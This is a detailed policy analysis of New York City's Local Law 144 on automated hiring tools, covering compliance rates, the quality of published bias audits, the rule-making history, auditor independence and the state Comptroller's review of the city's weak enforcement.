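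*Null Compliance* suggests that employers may have a motive to place notices poorly, because applicants who read them can ask for an alternative to the automated tool, and human review costs money. The law doesn't require employers to grant such requests, so the motive may be weaker than the paper implies, and carelessness would produce much the same web pages. Most applicants are less well placed to find the disclosures than the students were. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the organisation's own account of the study, points out that an ordinary applicant may not know there is an audit to look for.

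### Counts since 2023

In a later, longer search, described in the 2025 study *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities tried to collect every audit published under the law. They searched periodically for about 18 months from July 2023 and spent hundreds of hours locating and processing the documents. They checked employers' careers pages, job adverts, privacy policies and the websites of auditors, where one audit sometimes led them to several more by the same firm. They also compared their list with other researchers' lists.

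By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had 44 audit reports from 31 organisations. Some of these organisations were vendors, so fewer than 31 were employers. In September 2024, Columbia News Service had found 25 companies on a public tracker of audits, though two of the companies had since removed their reports. This was probably the tracker that Gerchick and colleagues ran, so the two counts are probably not independent.

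The ACLU team found audits for about ten companies in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, or about 2%. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant tracking software. The comparison is loose because such software often includes automated scoring but can also be little more than a database of CVs, and a company may use it without having any jobs in New York. If a fifth of the Fortune 500 used a covered tool for jobs in the city, audits at 2% would mean a compliance rate of 10%.

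Repeat audits allow a more direct test, because an employer that has published one audit has usually accepted in practice that it needs one every year. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the other 12 employers may have dropped the tool, and an audit from December 2023 would still have been current when the collection ended in early November. Even so, a renewal rate of about half is poor for the most cooperative organisations.

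New participants did not make up the difference. If 25 of the 44 reports date from 2023, then 19 date from 2024, and only about six of those came from employers with no earlier report. This gives little sign that employers were slow to notice the law and then began to comply, though the team acknowledges that it probably missed some audits.

The team also found that audits were disappearing as they collected them. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The team began saving permanent copies, but one report vanished before they had preserved it properly, so they had to leave it out of their data. The same search today would find fewer of the 2023 audits.

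Their count of published audits appears to be the latest systematic one. Some employers have continued to post audits, as PwC did in 2026, but no comparable search has shown whether the total has grown.

### A disclosure law with a known denominator

California's rules for data brokers show how much difference a list of covered firms makes. Data brokers trade in the personal information of people they have no direct relationship with. The state's Delete Act of 2023 requires them to register with the state's privacy agency, which publishes the register. They must also publish yearly figures on the requests they receive from consumers, such as requests to delete personal data.

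Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, visited the websites of all 522 registered brokers before and after the reporting deadline of 1 July 2025. They found that 9% had published everything required and about 54% had published at least a total number of requests. Because every broker on the list had registered as covered by the law, the researchers could conclude that the other 91% had not fully complied. The students who found no disclosures on 373 employers' websites could not conclude this about any of those employers.

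A register makes non-compliance visible, but the 9% shows that visibility alone doesn't produce compliance. A register also doesn't fully remove self-scoping, since a company can decide that it isn't a data broker and never sign up. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an analysis of four state registers which found that hundreds of brokers registered in one state were missing from others. Some of those brokers may have had no duty to register in the other states, so the denominator, the number of companies the law covers, is again uncertain.

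The agency also introduced a smaller uncertainty by recording a zero when a broker left a figure blank on its registration form. Researchers who used the register could not tell whether a zero meant that the broker had received no requests or had failed to report them, so they had to go back to the brokers' websites to find out.

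## What the published bias audits contain

The bias audits that employers have published often reveal little about how a hiring tool treats their own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues combined the results of the 44 reports they had collected from 31 organisations into one dataset. The reports covered tools from 22 vendors. Eleven auditors wrote them, three of which (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half.

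Many reports cover several tools or jobs. Gerchick and colleagues counted each combination of tool and job as a separate audit, which gave 116 audits in the 44 reports.

### How many audits show a disparity

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the two combined. With that many ratios, one can easily fall below 0.8 by chance, particularly if the group is small, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools were biased.

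This happens in the city's own sample results. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) gives an example of an audit of a tool that screens CVs. Of the 23 ratios, 22 are above 0.8. The other, for Native American women, is 0.789 because the tool advanced only seven of the 17 who applied. If it had advanced one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. An audit like this would count towards the 53%. But the auditor could have left that ratio out, because Native American women make up less than 1% of the data.

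Gerchick and colleagues also counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results. Of these sets, 23% included a ratio below 0.8, and none of those were breakdowns by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of White applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

The city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it can never give a ratio above 1. Some auditors departed from it, and about 63 of the audits (54%) had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI's audits of tools made by HireVue, an interview-software company, for four employers: JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Because of how DCI combined data, it sometimes compared groups with one that didn't have the highest rate, which can make a disparity look smaller. If the highest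 rate is 60% but the auditor divides by 50%, a group with a rate of 42% gets a ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.70.

*Null Compliance* gives a much more favourable picture of the published results. Its researchers found 13 different reports among the 18 that employers had posted. Of the 386 impact ratios they counted, only nine, or about 2%, were below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't match these counts.)

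The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the 2% is a share of ratios and the 53% is a share of audits. At 23 ratios per audit, 386 ratios would come from about 17 audits. The nine low ratios could have appeared in at most nine of those audits, or 53%, if each was in a different one. They were probably concentrated in fewer audits, so the difference in units may not explain the whole gap.

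The dates and samples differ too. *Null Compliance* covers reports online in the autumn of 2023, from a sample of mostly employers that recruit Cornell graduates. Gerchick and colleagues included another year of reports and reports that vendors had posted. Their figures also depend heavily on the four HireVue customers, which supplied most of the 63 audits with a ratio above 1 and therefore at least 32 of the 116 audits.

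Neither study can show how common low ratios are among all the hiring tools used in New York, because employers with bad results may not have posted them.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some of the applicants the tool had assessed. In several, this information was missing for far more applicants than it was available for. Auditors leave applicants with missing data out of the ratios.

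Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these missing applicants could change the results. Suppose an audit includes n applicants known to belong to a group, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them all. It is highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all:

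s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

For example, suppose a tool selected 20 of a group's 50 known applicants, another 50 applicants are unknown, and the most selected group has a rate of 0.45. The published ratio would be 0.40 ÷ 0.45 = 0.89, but the true ratio could be much lower or higher:

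| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out, as in a published audit | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| All belong to the group, none selected | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| All belong to the group, all selected | 0.70 | 1.56 |
| Ten belong to the group, none selected | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Ten belong to the group, all selected | 0.50 | 1.11 |

A ratio of 1.56 means this group would have become the group with the highest selection rate. Its ratio under the city's formula would then be 1, and the ratio of the group that previously had the highest rate would fall to 0.45 ÷ 0.70 = 0.64.

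When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. The test is deliberately extreme. The worst cases can't all be true together, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. The 70% also includes ratios that were below 0.8 to begin with.

Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. The last two rows of the table show how this works for a group that makes up a fifth of the known applicants. The share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 then fell from 70% to 28%. The researchers preferred the first version because earlier research suggested that people who don't give their race or sex are unlikely to resemble those who do. Still, 28% seems a better guide to how many ratios are in real doubt,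 and even that figure assumes the worst case for how the tool treated the unknown applicants.

Employers could remove much of this uncertainty, because they usually know which applicants advanced even when they don't know the applicants' race or sex. If the tool in the example selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants, the group's ratio must lie between 0.56 and 1.27, instead of between 0.44 and 1.56. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors put bounds on every ratio and publish the selection rate of the unknown applicants, which the city doesn't require.

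Missing data may matter less for other kinds of audit. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census data to simulate audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with all the labels but a different random seed and sample changed it in 54%. This offers little reassurance about New York's ratios, because Tomar measured how each group fared using the true labels, which the city's auditors don't have.

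Tomar's reruns suggest caution about naming the group a tool treats worst. In about 58% of them, a different combination of race and sex had the lowest accuracy. Tomar recommends publishing such a baseline next to an audit's results so readers can tell a real difference from noise.

### Whose applicants the results describe

Many of the audits lacked basic facts about the tool and its use. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of first use for 86% of them or the type of job for 62%, and for four audits they couldn't identify the auditor. The date of first use matters because it can show whether an employer used a tool before auditing it. Some of the reports came from vendors, which don't have to publish this date, so the 86% isn't a violation rate.

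Of the 44 reports, 33 used historical data, seven used test data, and four were unclear about which they used. At least one of the audits based on test data gave no information about the tool, because the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a standard programming function that picks random numbers from a range. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so large groups will get ratios close to 1 however the real tool behaves.

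BABL AI's audit of HackerRank's image analysis system, also based on test data, found the same selection rate for every group. That could mean the tool treats everyone alike, or that the test was too easy to reveal a difference. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by a team linked to BABL AI, sets stricter criteria for test data than many readers would expect from these reports. Under its criteria, an auditor should see evidence that the historical sample is too small, a justification for not using it, and an account of how the test data was collected.

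Historical data can also mislead if it comes from several employers. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men but only 25 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.5. A larger employer uses the same tool with a different cut-off and selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. Pooling their records gives rates of 50% for men and 47.5% for women. Both employers can then post a ratio of 0.95, and an applicant to the first couldn't tell from it that the employer's tool selects women half as often as men. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of a pooled audit's data came from the employer that had posted it.

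The researchers also found "silent duplicates", which are identical results that appear in different employers' reports with no indication that they are the same. For example, a table in Pfizer's 2023 report matches one in Burlington's report on hiring interns and new graduates. All the duplicates were in DCI's audits, and all but one of the reports involved HireVue tools. Pooling is a likely cause, but the researchers couldn't confirm it in every case.

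*Null Compliance* states that each employer must publish a unique report, but this appears to be wrong, because the city lets employers share a pooled audit. Still, a reader who finds the same good ratio on four careers pages may mistake one piece of evidence for four.

The rules also don't specify where or when the data must have been collected. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, suspect from the mix of races in some published audits that the applicants weren't from New York. They propose requiring data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. A few of the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, so an employer can meet the yearly deadline without measuring anything new. A 12-month limit would have changed those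 audits, but it would also shrink the samples, which are already too small for some groups.

### Criticism of the prescribed measures

Much of the technical criticism comes from companies that sell audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells bias-auditing software and would benefit from a law that required more elaborate testing. Filippi and Zannone work for Holistic AI, one of the two most common auditors in the dataset, and their paper criticises the measure used for tools that score applicants. Their argument rests on calculations that anyone can check, so their commercial interest matters less.

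Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that the city's above-median measure for scoring tools can hide large differences at other cut-offs. In one of their examples, two groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same average, 50, but different spreads. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 5 for one group and 15 for the other, half of each group still scores above 50, so the audit shows a perfect ratio of 1.

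An employer that advances everyone above 60 would select about 2% of the first group and 25% of the second, which gives the first group a ratio of 0.09. At a cut-off of 40, the second group does worse, with a ratio of 0.77. The same tool can therefore disadvantage either group, depending on a cut-off that the audit does not account for.

Filippi and colleagues also tested the measure on real data from a recruitment company, covering 77,460 candidates and ten scoring models. The company advanced candidates who scored above 50 out of 100. For each model, the researchers compared the ratios at this cut-off with those at the median, once for sex and once for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the two methods agreed on which groups fell below 0.8. In three, a ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but not at the median, and in the other, a group's ratio was below 0.8 only at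 the median.

One of the three hidden cases was trivial, with a ratio of 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cut-off. In the other two, which were more serious, candidates of two or more races had ratios of 0.85 and 0.88 at the median but 0.75 and 0.78 at the cut-off. So in this dataset the city's measure was usually right, but it missed some disparities that affected who advanced.

The errors could be larger at employers that reject most applicants. In a comment published on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, NYU Langone Health reported receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, or about 29 per position. Even if it interviewed five people for each position, only the top 17% of applicants would get an interview, a cut-off far above the median.

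As alternatives, Filippi and colleagues propose the average impact ratio across all possible cut-offs and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For one of the groups the median had missed, the average was 0.83, but the ratio reached 0.8 at only 65% of cut-offs. If an employer uses a fixed cut-off, Filippi and colleagues agree that the auditor should calculate the ratio at that cut-off. That seems the best rule for a single employer, but it doesn't work for a pooled audit of employers with different cut-offs.

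Holistic AI raised a similar objection with the city in January 2023, warning that the measure could be misleading when scores cluster around two values. The final rule kept the median, which was still an improvement on the city's first draft. That draft compared groups' average scores and missed even more bias in tests by Filippi and colleagues.

The rule that lets auditors omit groups below 2% of the data has also drawn objections. *Null Compliance* found that auditors omitted 20% of the impact ratios on this ground, mostly for Indigenous groups. The share could be even higher. Census figures cited by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that if a tool's applicants matched the city's population, eight of the 23 ratios would be for groups below 2%, including men and women of two or more races.

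Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the exclusion, but the city's example of 17 Native American women shows why auditors might hesitate to publish a ratio for a very small group. The existing duty to publish an omitted group's size and rate is a reasonable compromise, because readers can calculate the missing ratio from them and see how few people it describes.

Even an accurate impact ratio doesn't show why groups fare differently. One group may have more of the relevant experience, or the tool may react to something that signals race, such as a name. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of bias in AI agents, checks for the second problem with invented profiles whose names suggest different groups. It recommends that a full audit report the impact ratio along with how often changing only the name changes the decision and how much it changes the score. These tests could be run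 before a tool has any applicants, but they can't replace records of how it treats real ones.

A low impact ratio can also favor the group concerned. HackerRank's plagiarism detector "selects" people it suspects of cheating. If it flags 2% of men and 4% of women, men have an impact ratio of 0.5 even though they fare better. Gerchick and colleagues left HackerRank's tools out of their analysis of impact ratios for this reason.

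### What auditors and vendors claim

Cen and Alur point out that the city lets auditors decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The published audits rarely stated how much access the auditor had to the tool. Some contained errors that a careful reader could spot, such as selection rates that didn't match the applicant numbers in the same table.

The city sets no pass mark, so some auditors and vendors have supplied their own. One audit based entirely on test data rated every result green, for "clear". A vendor announced that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor passed tools even where race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit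 in which that auditor had failed a tool.

They recommend official guidelines for reaching and explaining an overall verdict. Clear verdicts would help applicants who can't interpret a table of ratios, but only if the underlying data is sound. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that auditors depend on data from the companies they audit. They suggest that regulators thoroughly re-examine a small random sample of audited tools, running each one to check that the data matches the real system. Each check would be expensive, but the prospect of one could deter many more companies from reporting false data.

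### A repository, an archive and a common format

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, several of which would make audits easier to find and compare. Employers would send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all on one website. Employers would also post the audits on their own sites at a standard address that includes the name of the law and the year. *Null Compliance* also calls for a common repository and a consistent format.

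A repository would also make it harder for employers to overwrite old results unnoticed, as some in New York have done. Under the proposal, every audit would have its own permanent web address, and employers would have to keep old audits online.

The researchers also want audits in a format that software can read, because the reports came as documents, slide presentations and web pages, and even with custom software the team had to copy some tables by hand. They want each audit to include an identifier and version number for the tool, the date of its first use and the period the data covers. This would help readers spot shared results and tell whether a ratio had changed because the vendor altered the tool or because the auditor used different data.

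These changes would cost little compared with the audits, but they wouldn't supply missing data on applicants' race and sex or correct a poorly chosen cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues go further and propose that employers register a compliant audit with the agency before they use a tool. The agency could then check for an audit as soon as it learned that an employer was using a covered tool. Employers would still decide for themselves whether the law covered them, though, which is also a problem with California's register of data brokers.

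## Interviews with auditors and the record of the rule-making

A search of an employer's website can show that an audit is missing but not why. Auditors can often explain this because they know which clients paid for an audit and what happened to it afterwards. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people involved with Local Law 144, most of them auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. They also analysed the letters that companies, lawyers and campaigners sent to the city while it was drafting the rules. The letters show who wanted a narrow definition of a covered tool and how the definition became so narrow.

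### The interviewees

The researchers found auditors through the published audits, their own contacts and the recommendations of people they had already interviewed. They sent 42 invitations. (A preprint, also titled *Auditing Work* (2024), counts 16 interviews and ends in December 2023, so the researchers evidently added one more.)

Eleven of the 17 interviewees, from nine organisations, carried out bias audits. The rest mostly prepared companies for audits, certified other people's audits or had worked for hiring platforms. None represented an employer that had to comply, applicants or DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law. Nine organisations is a small sample, but the industry is small too. Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 auditors behind the 44 published reports they collected.

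Four of the researchers labelled passages in the transcripts by topic and then merged the resulting 102 labels into 16. Two researchers separately applied the final labels to each interview. The paper doesn't report how often the two agreed, and it seldom gives the number of interviewees who held a view. The interviews are therefore good evidence that something happens, but they don't reliably show how often.

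In January 2023 Jacob Metcalf, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote to DCWP on behalf of the institute Data & Society to ask for a wider definition. The researchers acknowledge in the paper that they wrote some of the comments they analyse.

### Two words removed from the definition

The 2021 statute covers software that "substantially assists" a hiring decision but doesn't define the phrase, so DCWP had to define it. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023), a law firm's note to its clients, dates the agency's first draft to 23 September 2022 and its second to 23 December.

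| Stage | When software "substantially assists" a decision |
| --- | --- |
| Statute, November 2021 | Not defined |
| First draft rule, September 2022 | It is the only factor, outweighs every other criterion, or is used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions |
| Second draft, December 2022 | The same, without "or modify" |
| Final rule, April 2023 | The same as the second draft |

Suppose a recruiter rates an applicant seven out of ten, then lowers the rating to five after seeing the software's low score. The score has modified the recruiter's conclusion without overruling it. The first draft of the rule would have covered this use regardless of how much weight the employer gave the score. Under the final rule, this employer needs an audit only if the score outweighs every other criterion.

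DCWP also limited the law to software in which a computer at least partly works out which inputs matter and by how much. Groves and colleagues point out that this excludes a program whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

Groves and colleagues counted 46 comments on the second draft. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, seven from software developers, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from hiring platforms. Labour unions were poorly represented, and few comments discussed in detail how the rules would affect applicants.

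DCWP published the letters as *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). Critics of the definition mostly objected that employers could easily avoid it by choosing how to describe their use of a tool. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would present every use of a tool as part of a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor dominated. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit, expected them to call the software's output a recommendation, which staff would then approve without scrutiny. BABL AI, an audit firm, noted that interview software typically shows a candidate's profile on the same screen as the score, or a click away. An employer could point to the profile as another factor even if no one read it.

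Other critics doubted that anyone could apply the test. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, said very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a decision. Data & Society asked whether a score weighted at 49% would fall outside the law while one weighted at 20% was covered. On a literal reading, the 49% score falls outside the law if one other criterion has the remaining 51%, and the 20% score is covered if eight others have 10% each.

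BABL AI and Credo AI stood to gain from a law that covered more tools, but CDT and Sanford Heisler Sharp, which don't sell audits, made much the same argument. Later events have tended to support that argument. By September 2023, an auditor had told Fleischer-Black that several clients had dropped their audits because of the final definition.

### The business case for a narrow law

Employers and software companies had reasonable arguments as well. ADP, which handles payroll and recruitment for over a million employers, praised the three-part test in October 2022 because it confined the law to tools that are the primary factor in a decision. ADP feared that without this limit the law would interfere with "supplemental uses" of machine learning. An employer that uses a score only to break ties would have to pay for the same yearly audit as one that rejects thousands of people with it.

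The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, stressed the shortage of workers at the time. Software lets an employer consider more CVs, so a rule that discouraged its use could leave some qualified applicants' CVs unread. The Chamber also argued that AI helps employers avoid their own unconscious bias. That may be true of some tools, and an audit would be a good way to identify them.

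BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Workday, expected the quality of audits to vary widely and companies to shop around for auditors, because there were no agreed standards for auditing AI and no professional body to train or discipline auditors. It also warned that published ratios could discourage applicants from the groups a tool selected least often. And it asked what an audit would mean if 250 of an employer's 1,000 applicants hadn't disclosed their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues later found missing data of this kind in 83% of audits.

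These are better arguments for a modest law than for this particular test. A test based on weights that employers don't record gives them little certainty. The software company TruEra suggested listing examples of uses the law would and wouldn't cover, which would have given employers more certainty without an exemption based on weights. The draft also didn't say whether a company must keep records to show that its tool is out of scope because staff can override the score. BSA itself raised this question in its letter, and said it took the draft's silence to mean no. If BSA was right, an employer can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool without leaving any evidence for an inspector to check.

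### How much the lobbying achieved

Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying led to the narrow definition. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law told them that AI vendors and large employers had pushed to weaken it. AHEAD, a coalition of local civil rights and community groups, made the same accusation in a January 2023 letter to the mayor.

The record fits this account but doesn't prove it. DCWP said it wanted a definition that was "focused", and the letters can't show who or what persuaded it. The city also turned down much of what business asked for:

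- The Chamber wanted the law to apply only where an employer relied solely on the tool. Since few if any hiring tools work that way, this would have left almost nothing to audit.
- The Chamber and BSA wanted employers to publish a general "statement on adverse impact" instead of the ratios.
- BSA wanted to drop the ratios for sex and race combined.
- ADP, BSA, the Chamber and the Partnership for New York City, which represents large employers, all wanted to let employers use their own staff as auditors.

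Business got more time when DCWP postponed enforcement from January to April 2023 and then to July. Employers could also still share an audit. But business gained the most from the definition, because employers outside the law's scope don't have to follow its strict rules on ratios and auditors.

### What makes an auditor independent

DCWP's first draft allowed an in-house audit, as long as the people doing it hadn't helped to develop or use the tool. The second draft barred anyone who worked for the employer or the vendor from doing the audit. ADP objected that a company's own experts often understand its systems best. The Partnership complained that the rule would give outside auditors a steady income, though employers had no way to judge their competence.

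The rule bars some people from being auditors but sets no qualifications for the rest. JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144*, an article on choosing an auditor, notes that the law requires no expertise, so in theory anyone without a disqualifying connection can claim the title. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed had backgrounds in statistics, software engineering, occupational psychology, ethics and law, and each tended to cite their own field as a qualification.

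The interviewees also meant different things by auditing. Groves and colleagues sort them into four roles:

| Role | What the client gets | Interviewees named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-audit | Help with collecting data and getting ready for an audit | 3 |
| Audit | The calculations and the report | 6 |
| Further guidance | Advice on reducing bias | 5 |
| Certification | Confirmation that someone carried out the audit properly | 2 |

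Both certifiers also carried out audits, as did four of the five people who offered further guidance. Some interviewees saw no conflict in this. One said that working closely with clients improved their handling of data, which made the audit better. Two others pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, which forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit. Two interviewees from the same company refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should assess but never advise.

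Those two also said advice earned more than audits, which a client may buy only once a year. An auditor who hopes to sell a client advice has a reason to avoid giving that client a harsh report. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with, and two thought the fee itself could compromise an auditor. Researchers have tested that concern in an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

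Some employers ran early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent. DCWP's first draft of the rule would have allowed this, but the final rule does not, so any employer that relied on such an audit after enforcement began was probably breaking the law. The interviews revealed this practice, which an applicant might never suspect from reading a table of ratios.

Groves and colleagues recommend official standards for algorithm auditors and an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria, had asked DCWP simply to copy the definition of independence that financial regulators already use.

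### Getting data from vendors

An auditor needs records of how a tool treated applicants, but the software vendor often holds them, and the law does not require the vendor to share them. One interviewee called vendors one of the biggest obstacles to clients' compliance and described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors had blocked their access.

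BSA and the Chamber gave the vendors' side in their comments to DCWP. BSA said that many different employers may hold the records, and that contracts or the law may forbid a vendor to collect them. It also noted that the rules set no limits on what an auditor could do with applicants' personal information afterwards. The Chamber feared that competitors could use shared data to build rival tools. Presumably some vendors were protecting themselves and others were protecting their customers, but the interviews don't show which vendors had which motive.

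An employer may therefore have no audit on its website because its vendor wouldn't cooperate. This explanation resembles waiting for an auditor, but *Null Compliance* doesn't list it. Vendor cooperation may also skew which audits appear. Fleischer-Black describes an audit posted by NBCUniversal that drew on 4.1 million applications to several employers using the same tool, and notes that vendors like the publicity from such audits. Tools whose vendors expect a good result are probably over-represented.

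Clients could be difficult too. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, with clients first suggesting that they must have sent the wrong data. Another had clients who didn't record race or sex and concluded from this that their tools couldn't be biased. Interviewees said that some auditors still guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, even though the rules forbid it. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the population is. If an auditor assumes that women make up half of both the applicants and the people selected, the impact ratio is 1 whatever the tool did.

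Even with full access, an auditor has a lot of freedom in choosing which data to use. An interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though the interviewee denied doing so. Cen and Alur note that an audit may leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the published summary discloses the choice, but this disclosure helps only if someone asks why the data was left out.

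Groves and colleagues would put audit duties on vendors or hiring platforms as well as employers. One interviewee suggested making vendors publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. A city can't easily impose such duties on companies based elsewhere, but a state or national government could.

### Audits that clients bought and did not post

In the interviews for *Auditing Work*, several audit providers said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths mark. Both statements appear in *Null Compliance*, which shares two authors with *Auditing Work*, but not in *Auditing Work* itself. *Null Compliance* gives no count of the clients or tools.

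The claim about unposted audits is the more credible of the two. An auditor knows who paid and can check the client's website in minutes. Auditors also gain little from making the claim, since it suggests that their clients break the law and that their audits go unread. Even a few unposted audits would matter. If only two of the nine audit organisations each had two clients that didn't post their audits, that would be four withheld audits, compared with the 18 reports that the student searchers found.

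However, "covered" was the auditor's opinion, and a client's lawyers may have disagreed, especially after DCWP published its final definition. Other clients may have thought they were complying. James Sherer, the BakerHostetler lawyer, told Fleischer-Black that some companies may think they have to show the summary only to candidates, not to the public. This reading looks wrong, because the law requires employers to post the summary on their websites, but an employer that followed it would be misreading the law rather than hiding a bad result.

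The claim that many tools fall below four-fifths deserves more caution. Auditors see only the tools that clients bring to them, and people who sell bias audits and advice benefit if employers believe that bias is common. *Null Compliance* contrasts the claim with the roughly 2% of published ratios that were below 0.8, but 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio that low. If the interviewees were counting every tool with at least one such ratio, "many, if not the majority" roughly matches the published audits and is no evidence that the unpublished ones are worse.

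One interviewee also objected to the city's formula. In traditional analyses, analysts choose which groups to compare before they look at the data, whereas the formula compares every group with whichever one turns out to have the highest rate. The interviewee said that this ruined the test's statistical validity and let people cherry-pick data to suggest that a tool was not biased. The formula could also make a tool look more biased than it is, because the highest rate may be partly due to chance, particularly when numbers are small.

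Some employers did post poor results. Among the five public audits that Fleischer-Black examined in September 2023, the snack company Frito-Lay's had ratios of 0.62 and 0.65. The insurer The Hartford, with about 140 applications for each of two jobs, posted ratios as low as 0.33 for its smallest groups. Its audit included a warning that such ratios "may be volatile or meaningless", which may have made them easier to publish. The other three audits covered large numbers of applicants and had no ratio below 0.82.

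The city could learn how often employers withhold audits by comparing auditors' client lists with what those clients post on their websites. There are so few auditors that this wouldn't take long. But according to *Null Compliance*, the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, and an applicant who has never seen an audit is unlikely to complain that an employer is hiding one.

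## The state review of how New York City enforced its hiring law

New York City has relied on complaints to find employers that break Local Law 144, and very few people have complained. The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025, the Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP had neither designed nor implemented an effective enforcement system.

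Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* is the most detailed published analysis. They write for DCI Consulting Group, one of the main firms that sell these bias audits. Stricter enforcement would bring DCI more business, and some of the faults the Comptroller's staff identified may be in DCI's own audits. Law firms that advise employers wrote the other main analyses, and they also gain when employers worry about the law. The accounts agree on the main findings, so these interests give more reason to doubt the firms' forecasts than to doubt their figures.

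### How the Comptroller's staff tested the system

The staff interviewed officials at DCWP, the Commission on Human Rights, and the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which had arranged to give DCWP technical help. They read DCWP's procedures and its call-centre records. They also phoned 311, the city's general line for information and complaints, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool.

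To test DCWP's judgement, the state auditors rechecked 32 companies whose compliance the agency had already reviewed. They also searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for vendors and users of hiring tools that the law might cover.

### Complaints that never arrived

DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and they told one to submit the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. DLA Piper doesn't give the number of calls, so the percentage may be rough. The city also failed to record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, so DCWP could not tell from its own complaint count how many people had tried to complain.

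The online route had problems too, because the instructions didn't explain how to complain about a hiring tool. When DCWP did receive a complaint, its records often left out the subject or outcome.

On 26 June 2025, a few days before the review period ended, DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a City Council committee that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law, and promised to continue an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). DCWP had held three public roundtables in May 2023, for employers, worker advocates and auditors, and Mayuga said it later sent information to community groups and business associations. The Comptroller's staff considered this outreach minimal and found that DCWP had never looked into why it received so few complaints.

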